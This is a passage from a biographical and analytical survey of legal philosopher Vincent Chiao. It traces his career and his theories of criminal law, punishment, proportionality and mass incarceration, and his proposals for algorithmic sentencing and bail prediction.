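# Vincent Chiao: from criminal law theory to algorithms in criminal justice

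## Training and academic posts, 1998 to 2026

Vincent Chiao is a philosopher and lawyer at the University of Toronto. He writes mainly about criminal law, including its purpose, what entitles a state to punish people, and what standards its courts, prosecutors and prisons should meet. He set out his general theory in a 2018 book, *Criminal Law in the Age of the Administrative State*, and published the first of several papers on algorithms in criminal justice the same year.

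Chiao's interests in criminal law theory and algorithms are related. Courts, especially in the United States, already use statistical scores when deciding whom to release before trial and, in some places, when deciding sentences or parole. Much of the debate about these scores is technical and concerns error rates or access to the code. But judging whether a program that helps set sentences works well requires a view of what a sentence should achieve, which philosophers of punishment have disputed for centuries. Chiao had already developed a position on that question when he joined the debate. He also argues that people should compare an algorithm with the judges and prosecutors it would assist or replace, not with an ideal decision-maker.

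### Philosophy, then law

Chiao took a BA in philosophy at the University of Virginia in 1998 and a PhD in philosophy at Northwestern University in 2006. He lists his dissertation in his curriculum vitae as *Self-Knowledge between Discovery and Decision*, with Axel Mueller and Marya Schechtman as advisers. The title suggests an old puzzle about the mind, unrelated to law: when a person asks herself what she wants, is she discovering something already true or making up her mind? He spent 2002–03 at the Humboldt University in Berlin on a German exchange fellowship. In 2006 he won the William James Prize for the best graduate student paper at the American Philosophical Association's Eastern Division meeting.

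By then he had started law school. He was a research assistant at Harvard in spring 2006, so the two degrees must have overlapped. That summer he was a legal intern in Strasbourg, where he helped draft memoranda for the Council of Europe's Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights. He received his JD, the American professional law degree, from Harvard in 2008. His earliest papers on criminal law, from 2009 and 2010, deal with action, agency and intention, as one would expect from a philosopher with his training.

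He turned down a Harvard fellowship for research abroad to stay at Harvard Law School as a Reginald F. Lewis Research Fellow from 2008 to 2010. In 2010–11 he clerked in Boston for Judge Juan R. Torruella of the United States Court of Appeals for the First Circuit. Clerks research points of law for a judge and usually help draft opinions.

Chiao has not presented any of this as a plan. In 2017, Joanna Langille and Sarah Bittman, then a doctoral candidate and a recent graduate at Toronto's law faculty, interviewed him and several colleagues. Asked whether he had always meant to go into law, he cited the sociologist Max Weber's view that "sheer dumb luck" defines an academic career, and said it still seemed true. Asked for essential reading in the philosophy of law, he named only Hobbes and Rawls. Both are political philosophers who ask what people living together need from public institutions,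 and neither is mainly a theorist of punishment.

### Toronto, 2011 to 2021

Chiao joined the University of Toronto's Faculty of Law in 2011. The Israel Institute for Advanced Studies' *Vincent Chiao*, a short profile connected with his visiting fellowship there from March to June 2016, lists him as an assistant professor at Toronto, but the University of Richmond School of Law's *Vincent Chiao*, a later profile, lists him as an associate professor there from 2011 to 2021. The most likely explanation is that Richmond applied his last rank to the full decade.

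He taught first-year criminal law, criminal procedure, administrative law and civil procedure, as well as seminars on criminalization and the philosophy of criminal law. He also founded an externship in appellate criminal law and won the faculty's Mewett Teaching Award in June 2018. Administrative law governs regulators, licensing bodies and benefit offices, and Chiao's theory of criminal law depends on seeing courts and prisons as institutions of the same general kind.

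Chiao's grants from these years were small, as is common in legal philosophy. He received $10,000 from the university's Connaught fund for new researchers (2012–14) and $5,000 from the Foundation for Legal Research in both 2013 and 2020. In 2021, Chiao, François Tanguay-Renaud and Boris Babic received a larger grant of $64,584 over three years from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, Canada's federal funder for those fields.

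From October 2017 to January 2018 Chiao worked as an Assistant Crown Attorney, or prosecutor, at the College Park courthouse in Toronto. He lists the post under visiting positions. Prosecutors decide which charges to pursue, whether to oppose bail and what sentence to ask for, so he exercised the kind of discretion that his papers examine, though his arguments do not rest on this experience. He had told Langille and Bittman in 2017 that most people who work in criminal justice have serious reservations about it at some point, but that practising lawyers lack the time and distance to think them through.

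In the same interview, Chiao named two favourite Canadian cases. One was the *BC Motor Vehicle Reference*, in which the Supreme Court of Canada held in 1985 that a province may not imprison people for an offence that requires no fault. He admired the way the court looked past formal categories to what was concretely at stake for the accused. The other was *Hare v Hare*, an obscure and technical case about the time limit for bringing a lawsuit. He found it refreshing after dozens of cases that came down to a court's sense of what was fair, and said it felt like actual law and not "just some more navel gazing by a bunch of judges". He also complained that Canadian law schools were obsessed with courts and neglected other legal institutions. These remarks suggest that he is unlikely to assume a judge's unaided sense of justice is the best a legal system can do, though an offhand answer about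 favourite cases is not evidence of a theory of algorithms.

### Harvard, Richmond, New York and the return to Toronto

Chiao held four affiliations between 2021 and 2024, and online biographies often stop at the wrong one. He spent 2021–22 at Harvard as the William Lyon Mackenzie King Visiting Professor of Canadian Studies. He already had his next post by then. The University of Richmond School of Law's *New Law and Leadership Professor to Join University of Richmond* (2021), an announcement from June of that year, named him to the Tyler Haynes Interdisciplinary Chair from fall 2022. The chair was a joint position in the law school and the Jepson School of Leadership Studies, whose faculty come from the humanities and social sciences. Chiao called his own interests "rather eclectic and interdisciplinary" and said he looked forward to dividing his time between the two. The announcement also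 mentioned a current research project on the rule of law in the "algorithmic state". (The rule of law is the ideal that public power is used only as general, known rules allow, with like cases treated alike.)

Chiao explained the move in the University of Richmond School of Law's November 2022 interview, *Get to Know Professor Vincent Chiao*. He said he had been at Toronto for more than ten years and wanted a change, that the combination of the two schools appealed to him, and that Toronto's weather "can leave something to be desired". He described his career as fairly conventional. He credited a good faculty at the start of it and a group of young academics at other law schools who shared his interests and still met regularly ten years later.

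By his own account, Chiao held the Richmond chair for one academic year, 2022–23, and was then a visiting professor at New York University School of Law in fall 2023. Richmond's profile still lists him as holding the chair, which is probably the source of many of the outdated biographies.

The date of his return to Toronto is less exact. Oxford Talks' *Professor Vincent Chiao* gives his affiliation as Toronto for a lecture on 16 February 2024, "The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene", so he was back by then. He may have rejoined the faculty before the term in New York, since visiting professors usually hold a post at another university.

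Chiao is Professor and Associate Dean, Graduate Programs, at the University of Toronto Faculty of Law, according to his current staff profile there, *Vincent Chiao*. He seems to have become associate dean in 2025. Sunshine List Stats' *Vincent Chiao*, which draws on Ontario's public-sector records, lists him as Professor of Law for 2024 and adds the associate deanship for 2025. The faculty is now called the Henry N.R. Jackman Faculty of Law, as in the University of Toronto's *Christopher Essert named dean of the Henry N.R. Jackman Faculty of Law* (2026).

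The University of Toronto Centre for Criminology & Sociolegal Studies, where Chiao has a cross-appointment, also lists him as Chair in Law & Technology (Innovation) in its profile, *Vincent Chiao*. The profile gives no dates for the chair, and neither the law faculty's profile nor Chiao's own curriculum vitae includes it. He has evidently held the chair at some point, but it is unclear whether he holds it now.

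Technology has become a stated part of Chiao's work. In another version of his University of Toronto Faculty of Law staff profile, *Vincent Chiao*, he lists public law, the philosophy of criminal law, and the ethics of emerging technologies in legal settings. He names punishment and the evolution of cooperation, and the rule of law as a "social technology", among his continuing themes.

### Theories of punishment, proportionality and prediction

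Chiao's arguments assume some ideas that are standard among criminal lawyers but less familiar to others. One case illustrates most of them. A cashier takes $400 from the till over several weeks, and her employer finds out and calls the police.

On a *retributive* theory, the state may punish the cashier because she did wrong and deserves it, even if punishing her would not prevent any further thefts. Chiao told Langille and Bittman that most legal theorists of the last generation had thought about criminal law this way and therefore treated it much like punishment in private life, where people ask whether the act was wrong and whether the person deserved to be punished.

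On *preventive* theories, punishing the cashier is justified if it reduces crime, whether by frightening other cashiers, keeping her away from tills for a while, or helping her to change. If a fine would achieve as much as a month in jail, the jail term is wasteful and cruel. The standard objection is that prevention alone sets no firm limit on punishment. A very harsh sentence for a petty thief might deter many people, but most of us would still think it unjust.

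*Communicative* theories treat punishment as a message. A parent who makes a child return a stolen toy and apologize is trying to get the child to see why taking it was wrong. On this view, a court that sentences the cashier is doing something similar, but it acts on behalf of the whole community and addresses an adult who can answer back. The British philosopher Antony Duff is the best-known defender of the approach, and Chiao reviewed Duff's book *The Realm of Criminal Law* in 2018. Critics ask why the message needs hard treatment such as prison when a public statement of blame could convey it.

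*Proportionality* is the principle that a sentence should match the seriousness of the crime and the offender's blameworthiness. The cashier should receive less than an armed robber because her crime was less serious. She should also receive less if an abusive partner pushed her into it than if she planned it for months out of greed, because she is less to blame. Retributivists rely on the principle most heavily, though many people with other views accept it as a limit. It is much more useful for ranking cases than for setting exact sentences. Nearly everyone agrees that the robber should get more than the cashier, but it is much less clear whether the cashier should get a fine, thirty days or six months. In the 2017 interview, Chiao described proportionality as a fairly loose standard.

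Judges make different kinds of decisions at bail and at sentencing. At a bail hearing, the accused is still presumed innocent, and the judge mainly has to predict whether she will return for trial and whether she will commit a crime in the meantime. Events will show whether the prediction was right, but only if the judge releases her. At sentencing, the judge has to decide how much punishment fits what she did, and nothing that happens afterwards can show that ninety days was correct and sixty was not. The distinction is not absolute, since judges often consider future risk at sentencing, and Canadian law also allows detention before trial to maintain public confidence in the justice system. But it matters a good deal for algorithms, because one can check a prediction against the outcome but not a judgment of desert.

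A *risk-assessment tool* uses statistics to estimate how likely a person is to miss court or offend again. Its developers search the records of past defendants for facts that went together with missed hearings or new arrests, typically age, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear, and give each fact a weight. Court staff then enter the same facts about a new defendant, and the tool adds up the weights and returns a score or a category such as "low risk". Car insurers do much the same when they charge a nineteen-year-old more than a forty-year-old, because they know how often young drivers crash but very little about the individual driver.

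A score of 20 per cent for the cashier would mean that roughly 20 in 100 past defendants with similar records missed court or were arrested again. Somebody would still have to decide, on other grounds, whether 20 per cent is too high for release. Faults in the records also affect the score. Where police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will have more arrests on file for the same behaviour, and the tool will rate them as riskier. The score also does not measure how much the cashier is to blame for what she took, so a court that used it to set the length of her sentence would be using an estimate of risk to decide what she deserves.

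## Criminal law as a public institution, 2009 to 2022

Criminal lawyers traditionally hold that nobody is responsible for a crime without a voluntary act. A driver whose first seizure sends her car into a pedestrian commits no crime, because the seizure is not something she does. In *Action and Agency in the Criminal Law* (2009), Chiao argued that the orthodox theory, which treats an act as a willed bodily movement, fails to explain why the law should require one. He called the requirement a rough generalization and proposed a "practical agency condition" instead. Under this condition, punishment is unjust unless the crime came about through the person's conduct, broadly understood, as someone able to act for reasons. That would excuse the driver but not a father who lets his baby starve by failing to feed it.

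Chiao's next article, *Intention and Attempt* (2010), was about attempted crimes, which raise an old puzzle about luck. Two people shoot at their enemies. One kills his target, and the other misses because the target bends to tie a shoe. Most legal systems punish the killer more severely, although both did the same thing with the same intention. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1989 that this practice works like a lottery, because both run the same risk of the heavier sentence when they fire, and chance decides who gets it.

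Chiao's *Ex Ante Fairness in Criminal Law and Procedure* (2012) examines when it is acceptable to give like offenders equal chances but different outcomes. *Ex ante fairness* is fairness in the chances people face before a decision is made, as distinct from fairness in the outcome. Suppose 1,000 people each hide the same income from the tax authority, which can afford to audit only 20 of them and picks those 20 by lot. Twenty people pay a penalty, but all 1,000 ran the same 2 per cent risk. That seems fair, mainly because the authority cannot audit everyone and auditing nobody would be worse. If it drew all 20 names from one neighbourhood, cheats elsewhere would run no risk, and the people audited could fairly complain even though they were all guilty.

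Equal chances do not justify every difference in punishment. A judge who rolled a die to choose between one year and five would give each defendant the same odds, but she has no shortage to cope with and could simply give similar offenders similar sentences. The idea of equal chances also applies to innocent people. In *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions*, Di Bello and O'Neil argue that innocent defendants have a right not to run a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants facing similar charges. Both versions of the idea require looking at how the system treats a whole population, because one defendant's file does not show the risks that others ran.

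### The public law account

Chiao's general theory starts from the same wide view. In *Criminal Law in the Age of the Administrative State* (2018), Chiao contrasts the theory with an influential rival view, that criminal law exists to vindicate pre-political rights and to condemn wrongdoing. Pre-political rights are those people would have even without a state, such as the right not to be attacked. On the rival view, criminal law has its own subject matter, certain moral wrongs, and its own response to them, condemnatory punishment.

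Chiao's first objection is historical. In *Review of Vincent Chiao, Criminal Law in the Age of the Administrative State* (2021), Peter Ramsay, a legal theorist at the London School of Economics, reports Chiao's argument that from the early nineteenth century states took over more and more of criminal justice, and used it to share the risks of lawful activities fairly rather than to punish pre-political wrongs. In an earlier article, *What is the Criminal Law for?* (2016), Chiao concludes that criminal law in a modern regulatory state is a coercive institution for enforcing rules, whether or not it also delivers retribution.

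The next objection is that a theory based on what people deserve in private life must still explain why the state may punish people in ways that individuals may not. If a man cheats his sister, for example, she may reproach him and refuse to see him, but she may not lock him in a cellar for a year. The theory must also explain why the state should spend money on punishment rather than on something else. Chiao does not rule out retribution as a proper aim of government. He asks why it should take priority when it conflicts with other political values, and he thinks reflection on relations between individuals cannot answer that.

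Chiao's own view, the *public law account*, is that criminal law is one public institution among others, subject to the same political standards. On this view, its basic job is to keep people cooperating with public institutions. Most people will pay for a bus if they think other passengers pay too. If they regularly see others riding free, some will stop paying, and the service may eventually end. A credible penalty deters fare-dodgers and also reassures honest passengers that others will pay. Chiao had been working on this idea of assurance for some years, and it appears in the title of a 2014 article.

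None of this shows that a particular use of criminal law is justified, since penalties can also stabilize a tyranny. A chapter of the book, *Criminal Law as Public Law II*, therefore sets two conditions. The institutions whose rules the criminal law enforces must be worth supporting, and its use in the particular context must be consistent with the principles that make those institutions worth supporting. A good public health system would meet the first condition. A law that jailed patients for missing appointments would probably fail the second, because it would make people ill and afraid for the sake of an institution meant to help them.

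Chiao judges which institutions are worth supporting by an ideal of equality that he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit and calls "anti-deference". Under this ideal, people should be able to live together without having to defer to anyone. According to Ramsay, this requires an equal say in making the law and access to the "central capabilities" that a person needs for a life without shame. A tenant who is afraid to complain about a broken boiler because her landlord might evict her does not have this kind of equality, even if the landlord is kind.

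Anti-deference is a separate step in the argument. Someone could agree that criminal law exists to support public institutions but judge those institutions by the liberty they protect or the welfare they produce. Eric Miller, a law professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, makes much the same point in *The End of the Criminal Law?* (2020), noting that several political theories could supply the standard. Finding anti-deference too vague or too demanding is therefore not in itself a reason to return to the moral view.

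### Assault and tax evasion

Tax evasion is the easier case for Chiao. Nobody owes income tax until a legislature creates one, so evading it is hard to describe as a wrong that exists before the law. Defenders of the moral view usually say that evasion is derivatively wrong, because once a fair tax exists, evading it cheats other taxpayers. According to Ramsay, Chiao argues that anyone who allows the state to punish only independent moral wrongs must give up using criminal law to back regulatory schemes, including the tax system. On the public law account, evasion can be punished because taxes pay for schools and hospitals, and people are more willing to pay if they know that others cannot safely refuse. The case for punishment weakens if the taxes mainly enrich a ruler's family.

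Assault is harder for Chiao's theory to explain. If one man breaks another's jaw outside a bar, the obvious reason to punish him is that he did something terrible to somebody. Chiao can say that violent crimes are often attacks on free and equal citizenship. A person who can be beaten into silence has to live on the terms of whoever is strongest, which anti-deference forbids. People also need assurance that they can safely go out unarmed. These are ample reasons for the state to forbid assault, but the account still seems wrongly to treat the victim's injury as secondary. Most victims would say that the attacker should answer for what he did to them, whatever the effect on general trust.

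According to Miller, Chiao makes three arguments against treating serious moral wrongs as the core of criminal law. First, people disagree about what is wrong more than theorists admit. Second, some apparently plain wrongs depend on legal rules. A cashier who takes $400 from the till, for example, steals it only because property law makes the money her employer's. Third, the remaining wrongs are a tiny part of modern criminal law, so they cannot explain the rest. The third argument works well against a theory of the whole of criminal law, but it is weaker against someone who thinks that assault and tax evasion need different justifications.

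### Objections to the account

The *Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies* published a symposium on the book in 2018, with a reply by Chiao to his critics. One contribution, *Responsibility and Criminal Law* (2018), is entirely about the book's chapter on responsibility, where Chiao addresses what may be the best argument for the moral view. On that argument, a state that declines to punish wrongdoers treats them as something to manage, when it ought to treat them as adults who must answer for what they do.

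Antony Duff's communicative theory is of this kind. He holds that crimes are public wrongs, which concern the whole political community, and that a criminal trial calls the wrongdoer to answer for them. Duff (2019) compares criminal law with codes of professional ethics, under which a doctor answers to other doctors for breaches of their shared standards. His theory is therefore partly political, and closer to Chiao's than the labels suggest. Duff and Chiao disagree about where the reason to punish comes from. Duff thinks the wrong itself gives the community a reason to call the offender to account, while Chiao thinks the reason depends on what doing so contributes to institutions that deserve support.

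Chiao's reply starts from the number of offenders who are never caught. If the police solve one burglary in ten, the state holds only one burglar in ten responsible. It could hold more of them responsible by hiring detectives, but the money would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from schools that would also teach people to be responsible. So even someone who cares greatly about responsibility needs a political view about how much to spend on enforcing it. This seems right, but it does not refute Duff, who can accept that the state's reason to call burglars to account competes with other reasons and still insist that the state has that reason.

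Duff also replied directly to Chiao's review of his book. In *Criminal Law and Criminalization* (2018), he thanked Chiao and three other commentators for showing where his arguments, and in places his own thinking, had not been clear enough. Chiao has since pressed the problem of the dissenter, who does not share the community's values and may experience its condemnation only as force. Chiao acknowledges that Duff has recognized this problem.

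Ramsay accepts most of Chiao's case against the moral view but thinks the replacement has too thin an idea of the state. He points out that crimes of violence usually require proof of a guilty mind (*mens rea*), while many regulatory offences do not. He explains the difference by arguing that a deliberate attacker denies in practice that the victim has rights. The state draws its authority from representing people as bearers of those rights, so it has to reject the denial, and it does so by punishing the attacker. He adds that if personal freedom is only one capability among many, a government may trade it away for the others.

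In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that social workers had not violated a child's constitutional rights by failing to protect him from a father they knew might be dangerous. Chiao rejects the decision, but Ramsay fears that a state with a duty to free everyone from private domination would start watching families closely to find out who was being dominated.

Chiao's book contains a partial answer. He treats the theory that punishment vindicates rights as another attempt to justify punishment regardless of its results. But he accepts that letting offenders go unpunished may damage cooperation, so punishment may keep some expressive role as a means of preserving it. Ramsay finds this inadequate because it leaves out the connection between rights and authority. The 2009 article on agency may help Chiao more, since it makes punishment depend on the offender's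 rational conduct. But this is a condition on when punishment is fair, and it does not explain why violent offences require a guilty mind and many regulatory offences do not.

Miller complains that the book contains very little criminal law. He counts seven cases, all from the United States and mostly about procedure. Actual criminal law, he argues, is full of moral language, such as guilt, fault, excuse and justification. A conviction publicly labels someone a criminal, whether for homicide or for a trivial regulatory breach. Without that moral claim, criminal law would be administrative law with heavier penalties. He thinks the “criminal” label is how the system makes its harsh treatment of poor and Black Americans look deserved.

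Chiao would accept much of this. He denies that criminal law has any "inner morality" and doubts that its procedures set it apart. People can also lose their liberty in hearings classed as civil, such as those that may confine them to a psychiatric hospital, and he thinks the protections should depend on what they could lose. Miller says that the change might be welcome. Miller's objection does show that Chiao is proposing a reform as well as describing an institution, and that renaming the courts would not by itself stop employers and neighbours from treating a conviction as proof of bad character.

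### When a prison system is too large

Chiao based his main practical argument against purely retributive theories on the size of the United States prison population. Stewart (2016) reports in *The Wrong of Mass Punishment* that about 0.16 per cent of Americans were incarcerated in the early 1970s and about 0.71 per cent, or more than two million people, in 2012. Canada's rate was slightly above 0.10 per cent.

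Chiao's article *Mass Incarceration and the Theory of Punishment* (2017) discusses theories he calls strictly deontological, which say when punishment is permissible without considering its expected costs and benefits. These theories apply to one offender at a time, so if each of two million prisoners is guilty and has a sentence that fits the crime, they provide no grounds for objection. Chiao finds this ironic, because the retributive revival was partly a reaction against the excesses that critics blamed on utilitarian punishment. Ewing (2022), in *Mass Incarceration as Distributive Injustice*, likewise concludes that the traditional justifications are poorly suited to explaining what is wrong with imprisonment on this scale.

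Retributivists can answer that many American prisoners deserve much less punishment than they got. Chiao thinks this answer does not go far enough. In a later post, *How much is too much?*, he cites one advocacy group's estimate that 433,000 sexual assaults occur in the United States each year and that 975 of every 1,000 perpetrators go free. That leaves about 422,000 unpunished assaults, close to the number of people who entered prison in 2021. If each assault had a different perpetrator, convicting and imprisoning even half of those offenders would raise prison admissions by about 50 per cent without imprisoning anyone innocent. Respect for individual rights therefore leaves room for far more imprisonment than there is now.

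He presented this as "Incarceration's Goldilocks Problem" at the University of Alabama on 1 February 2024. Doherty (2024), in *Vincent Chiao presents recent research in Washington and Alabama*, reports Chiao's thesis that the scale of a prison system can be unjust "even if no one's rights are violated". It is hard to say what the right size would be, and Chiao offers three measures, each more demanding than the last.

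Suppose a state has 1,000 prisoners and could release 100 elderly ones with no rise in crime. Imprisoning those 100 is excessive on the first measure, because releasing them would benefit some people and harm nobody. If drug treatment or better street lighting could prevent the same crimes as imprisoning another 200 people, imprisoning them is excessive on the second. Both measures are hard to oppose because neither requires anyone to accept more crime. But both also allow the state to imprison someone for years to prevent a single bicycle theft.

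The third measure permits a trade between the interests of prisoners and those of potential victims. Chiao admits that it sounds condescending to tell people that other interests outweigh their safety. He suggests inferring how much people value safety from the routes they take home, whether they buy alarms, and the damages they award as jurors. These choices are imperfect evidence, since a family without an alarm may be too poor to buy one rather than unconcerned about burglary. Chiao says the data would need correcting for morally important biases.

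These measures rest on a crime-control theory of punishment, so they are narrower than the equality standard in the book. Chiao still counts the unfair distribution of imprisonment as a separate injustice. A state could pass all three tests and still draw most of its prisoners from a few poor districts.

Hamish Stewart, a colleague of Chiao's at Toronto, thinks that retributivism can meet the challenge if it becomes political. On his view, the state punishes legal wrongs to maintain a system of equal freedom, and a country that punishes people in enormous numbers no longer has such a system. Stewart remarks that Chiao's 2016 article could serve, probably against Chiao's wishes, as a manifesto for this kind of retributivism. The reply shows that Chiao's argument does not defeat every theory with a retributive element, though Chiao had already exempted mixed theories. But Stewart also has to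 specify how much punishment is too much, which is the question the three measures were designed to answer.

### Proportionality as a convention

In *Proportionality and Its Discontents* (2022), Chiao argues that calling American sentences disproportionate explains less than it seems to. He defends a "deflationary" account, on which a system of punishment is proportionate to the degree that it fits widely shared norms about punishment. Calling a sentence proportionate therefore means that it fits those norms, not that some further fact about desert makes them correct.

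Two familiar difficulties lead him to this view. *Ordinal* proportionality concerns the ranking of cases such as the robber's and the cashier's. Applying it to all crimes requires a scale of seriousness that covers theft, perjury and assault, and a scale of severity that covers fines, probation and prison. Chiao's book proposes measuring severity by the capabilities that a punishment takes away, but this does not provide a scale of seriousness. *Cardinal* proportionality concerns how much punishment a crime deserves in absolute terms. Ranking cases does not settle this, because a country can preserve the same ranking by giving the cashier a fine and the robber two years in prison, or by giving them five years and thirty.

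The penal theorist Andreas von Hirsch tries to rule out the second country by arguing that very harsh punishments drown out the message of blame. Chiao is not persuaded, because a punishment that von Hirsch finds too brutal to express blame may seem to someone else the usual way of expressing it, and Chiao sees no way to settle the matter by reasoning alone. He also draws support from how legal theorists and courts use the concept, particularly the writings of Douglas Husak, a leading philosopher of criminal law, and the decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada.

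Chiao still thinks proportionality can matter. Sentences that fit shared norms may help to keep public faith in the courts, which a retributivist and a utilitarian could both want. Norms also change, and Chiao has defended American courts' practice of judging punishments by evolving standards of decency. Under that approach, a penalty that one generation accepts may become unlawful for the next. The obvious weakness is that a convention can be cruel. If most people in a country approve of ten years for shoplifting, the deflationary account seems to make ten years proportionate, and a critic has to object on other grounds. Chiao can appeal to the equality standard and the measures of excess, but he gives up the objection that the sentence is disproportionate, which many reformers rely on.

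The article fits his earlier use of proportionality better than its title suggests. In 2018 he had proposed a program that would predict the sentence judges in a jurisdiction would regard as proportionate. Past sentences are a natural place to look for proportionality if it is a matter of shared norms, but they would be doubtful evidence of an independent moral truth, since all the judges might have been wrong. Chiao notes that sentencing commissions often work in a similar way, and that the law in England and Wales expressly requires those drafting guidelines to consider existing practice. However, judges' habits may differ from the norms that the rest of the public shares. A program could also predict proportionate sentences perfectly without reducing mass incarceration, since such sentences can still be part of a prison system that is far too large.

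## The case for algorithmic sentencing, 2018 to 2021

Chiao presented his first proposal about algorithms, *Predicting Proportionality*, in a talk at the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics on 6 March 2018 and published it as an article later that year. His stated reason for writing it concerned sentencing more than technology. Judges in many jurisdictions have wide discretion and treat similar cases quite differently, which raises concerns about arbitrariness and bias.

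The order of his work suggests that Chiao came to the subject over a longer period. He had published an article on discretion and domination in criminal procedure in 2015, and his few months as a prosecutor ended only weeks before the talk. The timing is the only evidence that working as a prosecutor changed his mind.

### Predicting what judges would do

Chiao's sentencing algorithm would estimate what sentence a typical judge in her jurisdiction would consider proportionate for the cashier who took $400. A risk-assessment tool would instead estimate whether she is likely to steal again. In the notes to *Predicting Proportionality*, Chiao says that his program is not "actuarial" in the usual sense, because it predicts judicial opinion rather than criminal behaviour.

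Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the steps in Chiao's proposal. Someone first assembles a large set of past cases, with the relevant facts and the sentence in each. A judge with a new case enters its facts, and the program returns a predicted sentence, which does not bind her. Chiao would encourage judges to set the prediction aside in highly unusual cases and have them give reasons for the sentence they choose, so that sentencing does not become "an exercise in rubberstamping". Each new sentence is then added to the data.

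In an invented example, ten cashiers in one jurisdiction each stole about $400, pleaded guilty and had no record. Their judges gave them 20, 30, 35, 40, 40, 45, 45, 50, 55 and 90 days in jail. For an eleventh cashier with the same facts, the program would predict about 45 days, the average. A real program would learn from thousands of cases with differing facts. A judge considering 90 days would see that her colleagues usually give half that. She could still choose 90 if the cashier had tried to get a co-worker blamed, but she would have to give that reason.

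Chiao expects sentences to move closer to the existing average. With the program in use, the same ten cashiers might have received 35, 40, 40, 40, 45, 45, 45, 50, 50 and 60 days. The average is still 45, but the gap between the lightest and heaviest sentences falls from 70 days to 25.

One objection is that moral judgment follows no formula. Moral particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, hold that the same fact can count against someone in one case and in her favour in another. The cashier's twenty years with her employer might make the theft a worse betrayal, or might show that it was out of character, so length of service can't be given a fixed weight. Chiao replies that the program can work without fixed weights as long as there is some regular connection between sets of facts and the sentences judges give, whether or not a moral principle explains it. An experienced defence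 lawyer can often guess what a judge will do without knowing of any rule behind the decision. Chiao adds that it would be surprising, and rather disturbing, if sentences had no predictable connection with the facts.

This is his main difference from Bagaric and Wolf, who in *Sentencing by Computer* (2018) would program the weights directly and have the computer set the sentence. In their reformed system, robbery without a weapon starts at one year. A high degree of planning can add up to 10 per cent, and a guilty plea can take off up to 25 per cent. The program would apply half of each maximum, so a carefully planned robbery followed by a guilty plea would get a little over eleven months, if one adds the percentages. Chiao objects that this treats a sentence as a sum of separate factors, a view particularists reject. His program avoids that dispute, although an offender could check Bagaric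 and Wolf's arithmetic much more easily. The two plans overlap in existing systems that leave judges a lot of discretion, where Bagaric and Wolf would estimate the weights from past sentences.

The plans differ more in how severe the sentences would be. Bagaric and Wolf propose no more than six months for burgling a home, compared with 24 to 63 months under the US federal guidelines. Chiao's program is designed to keep sentences near the existing average.

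### Consistent sentences at the wrong level

Ryberg objects that less disparity need not mean more just sentences. Suppose that on the best theory of proportionality each of the ten cashiers should have received 10 days. Every sentence is then too long, by an average of 35 days both before and after the program. The program reduces one cashier's sentence from 90 days to 60, but increases another's from 20 to 35. Ryberg does not consider this case far-fetched, since most theorists of proportionality think that current sentences are much too severe.

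Chiao considers the reply that equal treatment has value even when everyone's sentence is wrong. He finds it appealing, but says nobody has worked out how to weigh equal treatment against giving people the right sentence. Consistency might also protect public confidence in the courts, though people may not notice disparities that follow no simple pattern. Training the program on ideal sentences would remove the problem in theory, but judges would first have to agree on the ideal sentence in a great many cases, and the results might be too far from existing law for anyone to adopt.

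Ryberg is right that consistency does not guarantee justice, but his example depends on treating every excess day as equally bad. If each excess day is worse than the one before, cutting 90 days to 60 may matter more than raising 20 to 35. Ryberg mentions this possibility but says he knows of nobody who has defended it. However, Thomsen (2020) writes in *Iudicium ex Machinae* that many theories of just sentencing treat departures from the right sentence as increasingly bad the larger they get. On those theories, narrowing the spread of sentences could be an improvement even if they remain at the wrong level.

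Chiao does not seem to have answered Ryberg directly. His later view that proportionality is a matter of shared norms partly answers him, because on that view no fact independent of those norms could make 10 days correct when they support 45. But Chiao would still need another way to lower the average sentence.

Thomsen would give a program more power than Chiao would. He defends automated sentencing, in which the program's output is ordinarily the sentence, though people would still choose the charge and decide whether mitigating circumstances exist. He would not train the program on past sentences, because he thinks it would at best reproduce their injustices more consistently. Instead, he would have programmers write in a theory of just sentencing, or several theories weighted by how likely each is to be true. In his example, three theories recommend 30, 180 and 135 days and have probabilities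 of 45, 30 and 25 per cent, which gives a sentence of about 101 days.

Thomsen mainly worries about penal populism, in which politicians appeal to uninformed public demands for harsher punishment. These politicians could write those demands into the program and remove the judges who now soften them. Chiao's proposal is less exposed to this danger because judges keep the final decision and the program learns from their leniency as well as their severity. But if a legislature raises penalties, judges will pass heavier sentences and the program will learn from those too.

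### The comparative test

In 2019 Chiao published a broader article on fairness, contestability and transparency, which covers bail and policing as well as sentencing. He argues mainly for the *comparative test*, under which critics should compare an algorithm with existing human decision-making, not with an ideal. Judges at bail hearings already make predictions, so Chiao sees the choice as one between ways of predicting. In his view, a fault that a program shares with judges is not by itself a reason to reject the program.

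He applies the test to race by measuring *racial skew*, the difference in racial make-up between the people who enter a stage of the criminal process and those selected at it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people come before a bail court, 400 of them Black, and the judges detain 200 people, 100 of them Black. Black defendants are 40 per cent of those who came in and 50 per cent of those detained, so the judges have added ten percentage points of skew. A program that detained 200 people, 80 of them Black, would add no skew.

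If the people it released also missed fewer hearings and committed fewer crimes, the program would be better than the judges on both counts. If it was more accurate but detained 110 Black defendants, somebody would have to decide how much unfairness the extra accuracy was worth. Chiao thinks the political community, not technicians, should make that decision.

A program that adds no skew can still pass on skew from earlier stages. Chiao's example is drug crime. Surveys suggest that Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at similar rates, but Black users are more likely to come into contact with the police. He accepts that a neutral bail stage would correct neither this nor the poverty and disadvantage that lead some people into crime. Judges also pass on the skew, because they look at many of the same arrest records.

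The measure has an awkward result here. A judge might release more Black defendants because she knows that the police have arrested too many of them. She would be adding skew in the opposite direction, even though she might be making the whole process fairer.

### The New York bail study

Chiao's main evidence was *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues, which he had already cited in his sentencing article. They studied bail decisions in New York City from 2008 to 2013. According to *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), they trained a program on 758,027 cases to forecast missed court dates and new arrests, and found that its predictions could in principle reduce both crime and the jail population. The program still predicted better than the judges when the researchers required the people detained to have the same racial make-up as the people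 arrested. Chiao thought this result, if robust, suggested that a program could improve accuracy without adding skew.

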